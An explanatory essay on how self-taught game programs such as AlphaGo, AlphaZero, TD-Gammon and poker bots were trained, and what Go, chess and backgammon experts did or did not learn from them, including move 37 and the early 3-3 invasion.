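# What human experts learned from superhuman game-playing AI

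## How the game programs learned and what learning from them means

Go and chess are two-player board games with no element of chance, in which both players can see the whole position. Computer programs now play both games better than any human. Chess came first, with IBM's Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue and the chess programs that followed it evaluated positions by criteria that grandmasters had helped to write down, so a player who studied their games was largely studying human chess knowledge applied at enormous speed. From 2016, programs from the London company DeepMind learned Go, and then chess, by playing against themselves, eventually without using any human games. They played moves that experts had overlooked or had taught their pupils to avoid. Experts have studied such programs ever since, and what they can have learned depends on how the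 programs came by their moves and on what counts as learning.

### The two games

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points (its "eyes") can never be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds. White moves second and gets compensation, usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. Territory is easiest to surround in the corners, so most games start there, and over the centuries players have worked out standard corner sequences known as joseki. Traditional teaching puts most early moves on the third line from the edge, which secures territory, or on the fourth, which builds influence towards the centre.

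Draws are common in high-level chess. Players value a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, and a sacrifice gives up some of that material for another advantage. The columns run from a to h, so "h4" means a pawn move on White's right-hand edge of the board.

Chess and Go both have too many possible continuations for a program to calculate them all. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Chess programmers had their programs stop calculating after some moves and score the position with a handmade formula. Nobody found a formula that worked for Go, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so the knowledge needed to judge positions had to come from machine learning.

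### AlphaGo

AlphaGo had two neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula, and training gradually adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The policy network took in the board position and gave a probability for each legal move. The value network gave a single number estimating the prospect of winning from that position.

Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. On positions it had not seen before, it predicted the player's move 57% of the time.

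They then trained a copy of the network through self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, 128 games at a time for 10,000 rounds. After each round, they adjusted the copy to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The trained copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.

For the value network, they had the improved policy network play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who had won. They took only one because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share a result, and in an earlier attempt that used every position of complete human games, the network had memorised the results.

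During an actual game AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search. It ran many simulations, each starting from the position on the board and moving down through possible continuations. At every step the simulation took the move with the highest value of

$$Q + u, \qquad u \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* the number of times earlier simulations had tried it, and *Q* the average evaluation of the positions it had led to. A natural-looking move therefore gets an early trial, but the bonus *u* shrinks with each visit and the results take over. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's verdict with the outcome of a quick, crude playout to the end of the game. After the last simulation it played the move with the most visits.

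The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 took its candidate moves from the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play narrows towards one. AlphaGo's first suggestions therefore reflected human habits, and its search had to find any unusual moves. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the imitation network also produced the famous estimate that a human would have had one chance in 10,000 of choosing "move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016.

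### Dropping the human games

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random moves and the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one with two outputs and did away with the quick playouts. Their method rests on the fact that a network plus search plays better than the network alone. So they had the program play itself with 1,600 simulations per move, and for every position they stored two things: how the search had divided its visits among the moves, and who eventually won. Then they trained the network to predict both. A better network made for a stronger search, which produced better games to train on, and so on round. Training made this quantity as small as possible:

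$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the predicted result, *z* is the real result, **p** holds the network's move probabilities, and **π** holds the search's move probabilities. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, *θ*, from growing too large.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. They took this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero's strategy differed in kind from human play. That may be right, but the percentages don't establish it, because a stronger player will sometimes choose different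 moves from weaker players even if they share all their ideas.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) trained a separate copy for each game. The chess copy trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program of the older, handmade type, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

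### What the training rewarded

The only reward in self-play was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero added 0 for a draw because chess games can be drawn. Captures and other moves before the end of the game earned nothing. A Go win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty, and a checkmate on move 20 counted as much as one on move 90. Length mattered only when a game ran past a set maximum. DeepMind then stopped the game, scoring a Go game as it stood and a chess game as a draw.

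AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. AlphaZero estimated the average result, so it valued a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing equally, at 0. Training of this kind doesn't reward a safe lead of thirty points more than an equally safe lead of one. The program can therefore give points away without lowering its estimate, which can mislead anyone who tries to infer its objective from odd-looking moves.

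### The programs that players use, and how strong they are

DeepMind published its method, and others reimplemented it. Leela Zero, a Go program, came from an online project that spread the computation over many contributors for several years. KataGo, another Go program, needed far less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, and released the code and the trained networks. Wu also trained KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, so it learned from more than the win-or-loss signal used by DeepMind's programs. Chess players have Leela Chess Zero, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, and newer versions of Stockfish, which evaluate positions with a neural network.

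Players and programmers measure strength in Elo ratings. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counted as half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Take a gap of 75 points in A's favour. The exponent is −75/400, or −0.1875; ten to that power is about 0.65; and 1/1.65 is about 0.61. Over 100 games of Go that means 61 wins and 39 losses. In chess it could mean 40 wins, 42 draws and 18 losses. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, but its own statement that 200 points correspond to a 75% chance of winning only works, roughly, with 10.)

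Draws squeeze the scale. AlphaZero's unbeaten match against Stockfish was a score of 0.64 per game, which is a gap of only 100 points.

For Go, the clearest measurement against people dates from January 2017, when AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master was a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, but its training had started from human games. A player has less than a one-in-twenty chance of winning 60 games in a row unless its expected score is at least 0.95 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of 500 points or more. AlphaGo Zero, after a longer training run of 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Their ratings were 5,185 and 4,858, a difference that predicts 87 wins for Zero, close to the actual 89.

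The programs' ratings are hard to compare with a human's. Silver and colleagues warn that ratings based only on a program's games against related programs are unrealistically high, and they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. The public programs have since had much more training. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo had beaten Leela Zero after 513 processor-days of training, and its later networks had over 15,000. In ordinary play, Go programs are probably several hundred points above the best professionals. A more precise figure would require serious matches on even terms, which leading players have little reason to accept. In chess, programs had already been increasing their lead over human players for two decades when AlphaZero appeared.

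### Repeating, adopting, understanding

Suppose a grandmaster studies a program's games and notices that it often pushes its h-pawn up the edge of the board towards the enemy king, and a month later she pushes her own h-pawn. What has she learned?

A player may learn only a move from a program. She remembers that the program pushes a certain pawn after a particular sequence of opening moves, and she does the same. This is easy to see in game records, because the move starts to appear soon after the program's games or analysis become available, and in the same positions where the program played it. If she plays no better than before once her opponent leaves the known line, she has only memorised a position.

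She may instead have adopted a practice and now push the pawn out of habit, even in openings that never came up in the program's games. Her game records would then show the push spreading to many different positions. But the habit wouldn't tell her when the push is a mistake, so an engine check of her games would find bad pushes as well as good ones.

If she has instead grasped the concept behind the push, she finds it in unfamiliar positions where it works, avoids it in similar-looking ones where it fails, and may find a different move that serves the same purpose. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and tests for it by transfer, meaning that someone who receives the concept should do better at a task. Showing that she has learned the concept requires testing her without an engine on positions she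 has never seen, and comparing her score with one from before the lesson. Including positions where the tempting move is wrong would make the result much more convincing. Her own explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because strong players can explain a move fluently but wrongly, and can also find the right move without being able to say why.

Statistics on tournament games rarely separate these cases. If professionals' moves match the engine's first choice more often than before, memorization may explain the whole increase, especially in the opening, where the same positions recur. Improvement later in the game, where almost every position is new, is stronger evidence of understanding, although players may just be calculating better.

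### Shared, human-only and machine-only knowledge

People can learn from a program only if it contains knowledge they lack. Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. The overlap is shared knowledge, and the rest of each circle is human-only or machine-only knowledge.

AlphaZero independently arrived at each of the twelve most popular human chess openings, so these are shared knowledge between humans and machines. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard joseki, but it ended up preferring variations that no professional had known, which were machine-only knowledge until DeepMind published them. Human-only knowledge is harder to find when a program wins every game, but some did exist during training. Human beginners learn early on to read a "ladder", a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but Silver and colleagues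 were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned this only much later in its training.

A program's superhuman strength does not prove that it has much superhuman knowledge. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of that strength: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack altogether. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge. Computing power accounts for much of the strength, and a human pupil cannot use it. AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 when it did no search and played whichever move its network rated most probable, more than 2,000 points below its rating with search. But 3,055 is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 using search on 176 graphics processors. The network's immediate judgement of a position was therefore enough for a good part of a professional's strength, and a person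 might hope to learn that kind of judgement. A move that only search could find may not rest on any idea short enough to teach.

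## Early cases in backgammon, chess endgames and poker

More than twenty years before AlphaGo, backgammon experts changed how they played after studying TD-Gammon, a self-taught program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM. It searched very little and relied mostly on its evaluation of positions.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, each player has 15 checkers on a track of 24 points and moves them according to the roll of two dice. The players move in opposite directions, and the first to get all their checkers off the board wins. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent from landing there. The opponent can land on a lone checker, called a "blot", and this "hit" sends it back to the start of its route. A player who wins before the opponent has taken any checkers off scores a gammon, which is worth double.

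Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that looked at the board and estimated the chances of four outcomes, a plain win or a gammon for either side. It played both sides, each time choosing the legal move with the best estimate. After every move, the training changed the network's internal numbers, *w*, by this rule:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

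*Y*<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at step *t*, and α is a small constant that sets the size of each correction. The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>*Y*<sub>k</sub> is the direction in which to change *w* to raise the estimate from step *k*. Suppose the network estimates White's chance of a plain win at 0.2, and one move later at 0.5. The rule raises the earlier estimate towards the later one, on the assumption that the later one is more accurate. It also raises the estimates before that, by an amount that shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back. When the game ends, the actual result replaces *Y*<sub>t+1</sub>. Over many games, the results therefore affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

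The network began with random moves, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it was hitting blots, avoiding leaving its own and building points. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the number of checkers on each point reached a strong intermediate level, about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games. The versions that experts later studied also received Neurogammon's handmade inputs, which encoded concepts that experts thought important. Although TD-Gammon was self-taught, it therefore evaluated positions partly using human concepts, which may have made its judgements easier for people to absorb.

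TD-Gammon's results never showed it to be clearly better than the best human players. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games to Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis, all among the best in the world. Robertie, a former world champion, wrote a short book about a 31-game match against it; the catalogue *Backgammon Books* lists the book under 1993. A later version lost to him by one point over 40 games, and in 1998 the program lost a 100-game series against the world champion by 8 points. Because backgammon involves dice, results from so few games are weak evidence of who was better.

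The experts learned more from their own analysis. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top-ranked players, went through dozens of the program's games and told Tesauro that its positional judgement was far better than his. He still claimed an advantage in some technical positions, where a human could calculate the right play. So an expert can learn from a program that is no stronger than he is overall, if it is better at some part of the game.

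### One opening roll

Backgammon players number the points from 1 to 24, counting from the end where their own checkers leave the board, and write a move from the 13-point to the 9-point as 13/9. Nearly everyone plays the 4 of an opening 4-1 that way, but players disagreed about how to play the 1.

The old play was 6/5, the "slot". It leaves a blot on the 5-point, the most valuable point to own early in the game, in the hope of covering it with a second checker next turn. The opponent's rearmost checkers are four points away, so any roll containing a 4 hits the blot, as do 3-1, 2-2 and 1-1, for a total of 15 of the 36 possible rolls. Another four rolls (6-2 and 5-3, each of which can come up two ways) hit the checker on the 9-point, bringing the total to 19. The new play was 24/23, the "split", which separates the player's two rearmost checkers so that they can escape or establish a point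 on the opponent's side. After the split, only six rolls hit the checker on the 9-point. The opponent can also hit one of the split checkers, but they have barely advanced, so the player loses little ground.

According to Tesauro, experts had almost universally slotted with 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 for thirty years. In 1992 Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon that included rollouts of these plays. In a rollout, the computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. The rollouts favoured the split. A few top players tried it and had some notable success in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, Tesauro wrote, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

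The most detailed figures come from a later program, GNU Backgammon, whose rollouts Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, published alongside a survey of what people played:

| Roll | Play | Games won | Gammons won | Gammons lost | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | Split: 24/23, 13/9 | 49.84% | 14.05% | 13.48% | +0.0024 |
| 4-1 | Slot: 13/9, 6/5 | 50.00% | 14.14% | 14.48% | −0.0063 |
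| 2-1 | Split: 24/23, 13/11 | 49.96% | 13.69% | 13.19% | +0.0045 |
| 2-1 | Slot: 13/11, 6/5 | 50.58% | 14.15% | 14.18% | +0.0088 |

With 4-1, the slot wins slightly more games than the split but loses more gammons, which leaves it behind by 0.0087 points per game, or about one point in 115 games. If that is roughly right, nobody could have confirmed the split's advantage by playing, because the luck of the dice is so large that detecting the difference would take well over a hundred thousand games with each play. The tournament successes that persuaded players were therefore no real evidence for the split, even though it was probably correct.

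The split wasn't a new discovery either. Keith quotes a 1975 book by Reese and Brinig that recommends it for a 2-1 and credits it with "some hidden power". He says players had argued for centuries over how to play that roll. This is hard to reconcile with Tesauro's claim that the slot was "near-universal", and Tesauro, as TD-Gammon's inventor, had an interest in telling a dramatic story. TD-Gammon seems to have revived a human idea that had gone out of fashion and given experts a number they could use to settle the argument.

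The rollouts gave the wrong answer for one of the three rolls, 2-1. In *Opening Rolls* (1995), a newsgroup post from the same month as Tesauro's article, Woolsey gave a milder account of the same rollouts and those of two other programs. He called the split clearly better with 4-1, a bit better with 5-1, and about equal to the slot with 2-1. He also warned that a program that played badly after its slot was hit would underrate slotting, because its rollouts would include those mistakes. By 2006, as the table shows, a stronger program rated the slot higher with 2-1, and Keith reports that most experts had gone back to it. He adds that the split's lead with 4-1 had also been shrinking as programs improved. This is what one would expect if Woolsey's worry was justified.

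Woolsey gave a reason for treating the rolls differently, rather than only copying the split. With 4-1, the checker on the 9-point already provides so many ways of making a good point that the player doesn't need the slot as well. With 2-1, that checker only reaches the 11-point. His explanation came after the rollouts, but a player could apply it elsewhere. Players who gave the split less thought did worse. The backgammon tutorial *Lesson 5* says that almost everyone took up the programs' opening splits in the 1990s and that players soon began making serious mistakes in other parts of the game.

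The best candidate for an idea that experts lacked comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He used two of his four moves to hit a blot and make his 4-point, and the other two to make his 7-point, a good place for blocking the opponent. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's play began the same way but used the other two moves to bring two checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. Experts considered the 21-point the better defensive post, so the move appeared to give up something for nothing. The program's rollout rated its play nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's, a difference more than ten times the gap between split and slot. Tesauro reports that experts accepted this result and concluded that the 17-point was in general a much better post than they had realised. Such a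 lesson can transfer to other positions, but he does not show whether it did.

### Chess endings computed backwards

Endgame databases let chess players study perfect play. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can calculate the correct result of every possible position by working backwards from positions where the game is over.

In the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, the four pieces can stand on 64 squares in about 15 million ways. The program lists each arrangement twice, once with each side to move, and marks every position in which the queen's side has given checkmate. It then finds the positions in which the queen's side is to move and can reach a marked position, and records these as wins in one move. Next, it records as lost for the rook's side every position in which that side is to move and every legal move leads to a recorded win for the queen's side. The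 program repeats these two steps, working one step further back from checkmate each time, until a pass through the list adds nothing new. If a capture leaves a smaller set of pieces, the program looks up the result for that set. The finished table gives the result of every position and the number of moves needed to reach it with perfect play.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built such a table for queen against rook and connected it to his chess program, Belle. Most players considered the ending a fairly easy win for the queen. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* explains that it looks easy because defenders usually don't know how to make it difficult. Belle could use the table to do so. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen against Belle, under the usual rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Perfect play wins the rook in at most 31 moves,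 but Browne gave up after 45, according to notes by the chess.com user DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*.

Browne prepared, asked for a rematch, and captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. Over the final 16 moves he repeatedly put Belle in zugzwang, where a player would be safe if he didn't have to move. DavidMMIX recommends remembering the technique. Browne had found a method he could use over the board and others could study afterwards, but he was still far from perfect play. Because he played two games and studied privately in between, it is also impossible to tell how much he owed to Belle's defence and how much to ordinary preparation.

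Two bishops against a knight was much harder. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz published a defensive position, with the knight close to its king near a corner, that they believed the bishops could not break. Textbook writers accepted this for more than a century. In 1972 John Roycroft, a British expert on endgame studies, showed that the bishops could drive the defender out, but the defender seemed able to set up the same defence in another corner. Thompson's computer then proved that the bishops win, apart from some exceptional positions, and that the win can take 66 moves without a capture.

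Roycroft went on to study this ending with Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain who wanted to know whether an expert could become skilled by studying such a table. Although Roycroft knew the ending as well as anyone alive and could use the table to look up the right move in any position, he did not master it.

A table of this kind contains no intermediate aims. It might record that one move leaves a win in 41 and another a win in 43, but not that the faster move denies the knight a particular square, or that this square will matter ten moves later. Human players work through a long ending in stages. They confine the king, drive it to the edge and separate it from its defender. When perfect play has recognisable stages, people can find and name them. Rubery mentions the "third-rank defence" in queen against rook, a name he takes from the grandmaster John Nunn. If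 the stages are obscure, the pupil has to guess which feature of a position made the move right, and a position that looks almost identical may need a different move. The pupil can't memorise all the positions either, because five pieces can stand on the board in some 900 million ways, counting duplicates and illegal positions.

The table also ranks moves only by how quickly they win. Against a human opponent, a slower route that the player understands is better to learn than a quicker one that depends on finding twenty unexplained moves in a row. Later researchers who wanted to teach grandmasters from AlphaZero's play chose positions that all illustrated the same idea, which left the grandmasters less to guess about what to learn.

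Backgammon players had an easier task. The opening position comes up in every game, and a player chooses between two or three sensible moves. These moves already had names, such as "slot" and "split", so the program only had to show which was best.

### Poker

In poker, players hide their cards, so a good strategy has to be partly random. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs that learned such strategies by self-play. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, over 120,000 hands. Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

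Libratus often bet far more than the pot contained, which few professionals did at the time. These "overbets" have since become normal in high-level play. Pluribus often made "donk bets", in which a player leads the betting against an opponent who was the aggressor in the previous round. Players had long regarded these as a beginner's mistake, but professionals now use them in selected situations. In line with professional opinion, Pluribus gave up entering the pot by merely calling, except from the small blind, the seat that has already paid half of the minimum bet.

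Not all of this came from the two programs. Brown and Sandholm did not release either one to the public, and professionals were already using commercial "solvers" before Libratus played its match. A solver computes a nearly unexploitable strategy for one situation. The user enters the stakes, the shared cards, the permitted bet sizes and the hands each player might hold, and gets back how often to take each action with each hand, such as betting 30% of the time and checking the other 70%. Nobody can memorise such tables for every situation, so professionals run many similar hands, look for a pattern that covers them, and drill it with training software that scores their decisions. They often restrict the solver to one or two bet sizes, which makes the strategy slightly worse but simple enough to play.

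### What a case history can prove

A single success is enough to show that experts can learn from a game-playing program. Experts revised their opening play after a self-taught program chose different moves, and a grandmaster learned to beat a perfect defender within the time allowed. Failures are harder to interpret. Roycroft's shows that an expert with unlimited access to correct answers may still not achieve mastery, but someone else, or Roycroft with a better method of study, might have succeeded.

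These cases are poor evidence of how often experts learn from programs, because people mostly record the striking ones. Tesauro had good reason to write about the opening rolls on which top players changed their minds, but much less reason to look for cases where they ignored TD-Gammon's advice.

Causes are just as hard to identify. Backgammon players heard the case for splitting from TD-Gammon, at least two other programs, Robertie's article and tournament winners, all within a few years. Keith's survey covers about 2,500 games for each roll, played on an online server from 1994 to 2004, mostly between advanced players and experts. It found 74.5% splitting with 4-1 and 20.3% still slotting. It can't show when players switched, because the games begin two years after Robertie's article and the survey pools the whole decade. Finding that out, and whether their play improved, would require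 dated games from before and after a program appeared, and a way to score the moves.

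## Move 37 and the change in professional Go openings

Databases of professional Go games include the date of every game, so they show when players took up a program's move and how often they played it. Programs began to influence professional play with a match in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Lee had looked at AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, thought it played like a top amateur, and predicted that he would crush it. AlphaGo had trained for another five months since those games, and it beat him 4–1. Two moves from the match became famous, one by AlphaGo and one by Lee.

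### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Near the end of the first hour, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right edge, in an area with few other stones. The stone was one step diagonally towards the centre from a white stone on the fourth line.

Players call this a "shoulder hit". The opponent usually answers by pushing along underneath it, which gains territory at the side but gives the other player a wall of stones facing the centre. Players traditionally considered this a fair trade against a stone on the third line, but against a stone on the fourth line the opponent's territory is one row deeper, and they thought that was too much to give up for a wall.

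Michael Redmond, a professional who was commenting on the game live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought somebody had entered the move wrongly. In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a spectator describes how the commentators first thought it was a misclick, then didn't understand it, then called it a known bad move, and finally wondered whether it might be good. Fan Hui, who was watching in Seoul, took about ten seconds to see how the stone fitted the rest of the position, and then kept repeating how beautiful it was. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and eventually lost. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind. Dean quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

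The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the imitation network's estimate of how likely a strong player was to choose move 37 in that position. It doesn't measure how good the move was. With a probability that low, AlphaGo had to rely heavily on its search to select the move. The search formula gives an untried move rated at 1 in 10,000 the same bonus as a move rated at 1 in 10 that the search has already tried 999 times. AlphaGo would normally try such a move only after examining the natural ones at length, and would keep returning to it only if the resulting positions looked good.

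On the match's tenth anniversary, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called move 37 decisive. He writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This is weak evidence that AlphaGo foresaw the stone's role, because a stone in an open part of the board often matters to later fighting, and AlphaGo chose all its later moves with the stone already on the board.

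Current engines' evaluations don't show that move 37 was decisive either. KataGo's main developer, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, reports that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes at that move or over the next few. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good.

KataGo, however, would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before doing any search. This figure and AlphaGo's measure different things, because AlphaGo's imitation network predicted human moves and KataGo's was trained on self-play. Still, a move that was very unlikely based on human games is an obvious candidate for a network trained on self-play.

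According to the developer, the difficulty of Move 37 lay in judging whether the shapes that could follow would be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals in 2016 could easily foresee those shapes, but they couldn't judge their long-term value. The developer doubts that anyone could usefully put the reasons for the move into words. Professionals who would find it natural today probably do so because of years of practice with engines, not because they learned an argument for it.

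### Move 78

Lee had already lost the match before the fourth game, and halfway through that game he was doing badly again. He thought for half an hour, then played move 78, wedging a white stone between black stones in the centre. AlphaGo's next move was a mistake, but its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. The estimate did not fall sharply until move 87, and AlphaGo later resigned.

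Hassabis explained the next morning that AlphaGo had given this move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37. AlphaGo's search had favored move 37 despite the low probability. Because Lee's move was rated so unlikely, the search had spent little effort on what would follow it, and AlphaGo answered badly.

Many professionals called Lee's move 78 a divine move. At a tenth-anniversary event reported by 김 (2026), in *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”*, Lee said that he would never have played it against a human. He played it solely to trigger a bug in AlphaGo, and it was the only time he had deliberately made a move that went against his beliefs about Go. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* adds that he felt he had cheated, so he played the fifth game without such tricks and lost. Move 78 worked against the program, but Lee himself didn't regard it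 as a lesson about Go.

### What could be copied

Move 37 was also hard to turn into a lesson. It suited one particular whole-board position, which almost certainly won't come up again in a serious game. A player who simply started playing fifth-line shoulder hits would play most of them in the wrong place. It is hard to say whether professionals play more of them now, because that would require a count from before and after 2016. KataGo's developer thinks later surprises from engines have affected professional play much more.

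The first effect was probably that players became more willing to experiment. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said in 2017 that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before. His remark appears in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), which DeepMind published to introduce its next event, so a warm tone is expected. Baker worked on AlphaGo, and Fan is Fan Hui, who lost to it.

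Corner sequences are much easier to copy. Like the opening rolls in backgammon, they come up in practically every game.

### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often begin a corner by placing a stone on the "star point", where the fourth lines from the two edges cross. An opponent can invade the corner by playing on the 3-3 point, which is one step diagonally closer to the corner, where the third lines cross. The invader normally survives and takes the corner territory, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

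Every trained player knew this sequence and knew not to play it early. The wall was thought to be worth far more than the corner, especially at the start, when it had a whole empty board to influence. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that anyone who invaded under a lone star-point stone would have been ridiculed. The invasion was acceptable only once the defender had added stones along both sides, which made approaching the corner from outside unattractive.

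AlphaGo invaded early but stopped the textbook sequence after eight moves. In the traditional version, the invader (say Black) plays two more moves along the second line, and White answers the first by blocking and the second by protecting the wall. These four moves make Black's corner safe, but they also repair the weak points in White's wall. Black has the next turn either way, so Black does not lose a turn by leaving them out. Baker and Fan explain that Black's corner is then slightly less secure, but that Black can still either escape along the side or finish the sequence later, because White cannot prevent both. White's wall is left less solid and has less influence. Lin calls the four moves a blind spot because everyone who had learned the sequence played them automatically.

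AlphaGo Master began its 60 online games at the end of December 2016 and invaded early in only two of them, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. On 10 April 2017, Baker and Fan wrote that at least one professional had already tried the invasion in an official game. Lin's examples begin with a game between Yu Zhiying and Park Yeonghun on 27 March. At this stage, professionals generally used the invasion to give the opponent a wall, then immediately placed a stone that limited the wall's usefulness.

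The Chinese professional Li Zhe then proposed a different reason for the invasion. He thought it took away the star-point stone's base, the space along the edge where the stone could be made safe, and that the usual approach from outside was too gentle. In this view, the "wall" is a group of stones that may need defending. On 27 April he invaded at move 7 against Li Xuanhao and then played in the middle of the side, which made it hard to tell which player was attacking.

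Ke Jie, the world champion, adopted the idea fastest. He used it in almost every official game over the following weeks, and on 16 May he invaded at move 6 against Li Qincheng. He won nearly all these games, but he was also the best player in the world, so the wins are weak evidence that the invasion was good. Lin points out that both players mistimed one of the follow-up exchanges in the Li Qincheng game, which he attributes to inexperience with the shape.

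Still, professionals did more than copy Master. They had seen it invade twice in 60 games, never before move 19, but Li Zhe's reason for the move implied that it should work much earlier. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* announced the release of 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, which DeepMind began to publish at the end of May. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Redmond counts about 40 early invasions in the set, including three in a single game, and says that this version would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting. Li Zhe and Ke Jie had anticipated this. They may have had help from another program, since Leela, the first strong one that the public could run, came out in February. But if they were working only from Master's games, they had inferred a general practice from two examples, which is close to grasping a concept.

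*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight alternating moves in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence after February 2017 had a share of 0% before then and reached 18.7% shortly afterwards. The main text doesn't name this sequence, but it may well be the shortened invasion, which is also eight moves long. Four of the five most popular sequences of the later period had been rare in the earlier one, and the old favourites quickly fell out of use. The variety of sequences shrank at the same time.

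By 2021 the change had reached ordinary players. *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a guide for amateurs by resigning in sente, describes the early 3-3 invasion as probably the most conspicuous change in Go strategy since AlphaGo.

### Walls lose some of their value

AlphaGo also departed from convention in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of corner sequences named after a cursed sword. The usual result gives one player the corner and the other the side. AlphaGo often preferred a variation in which it let itself be shut in, took territory as compensation, and left the opponent with a powerful wall. Most players would have rejected this at once. AlphaGo then played as if the wall were less valuable than it looked, and sometimes attacked it. Kim Jiseok, who had faced Master's invasion a few months earlier, played the variation in a tournament game and won.

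In another game, AlphaGo placed six stones in a row along the second line, for just four points of territory. Go players have a saying that the second line brings only defeat. The stones made a bad shape but kept two groups of white stones apart, and AlphaGo then gradually wore down the influence White had gained.

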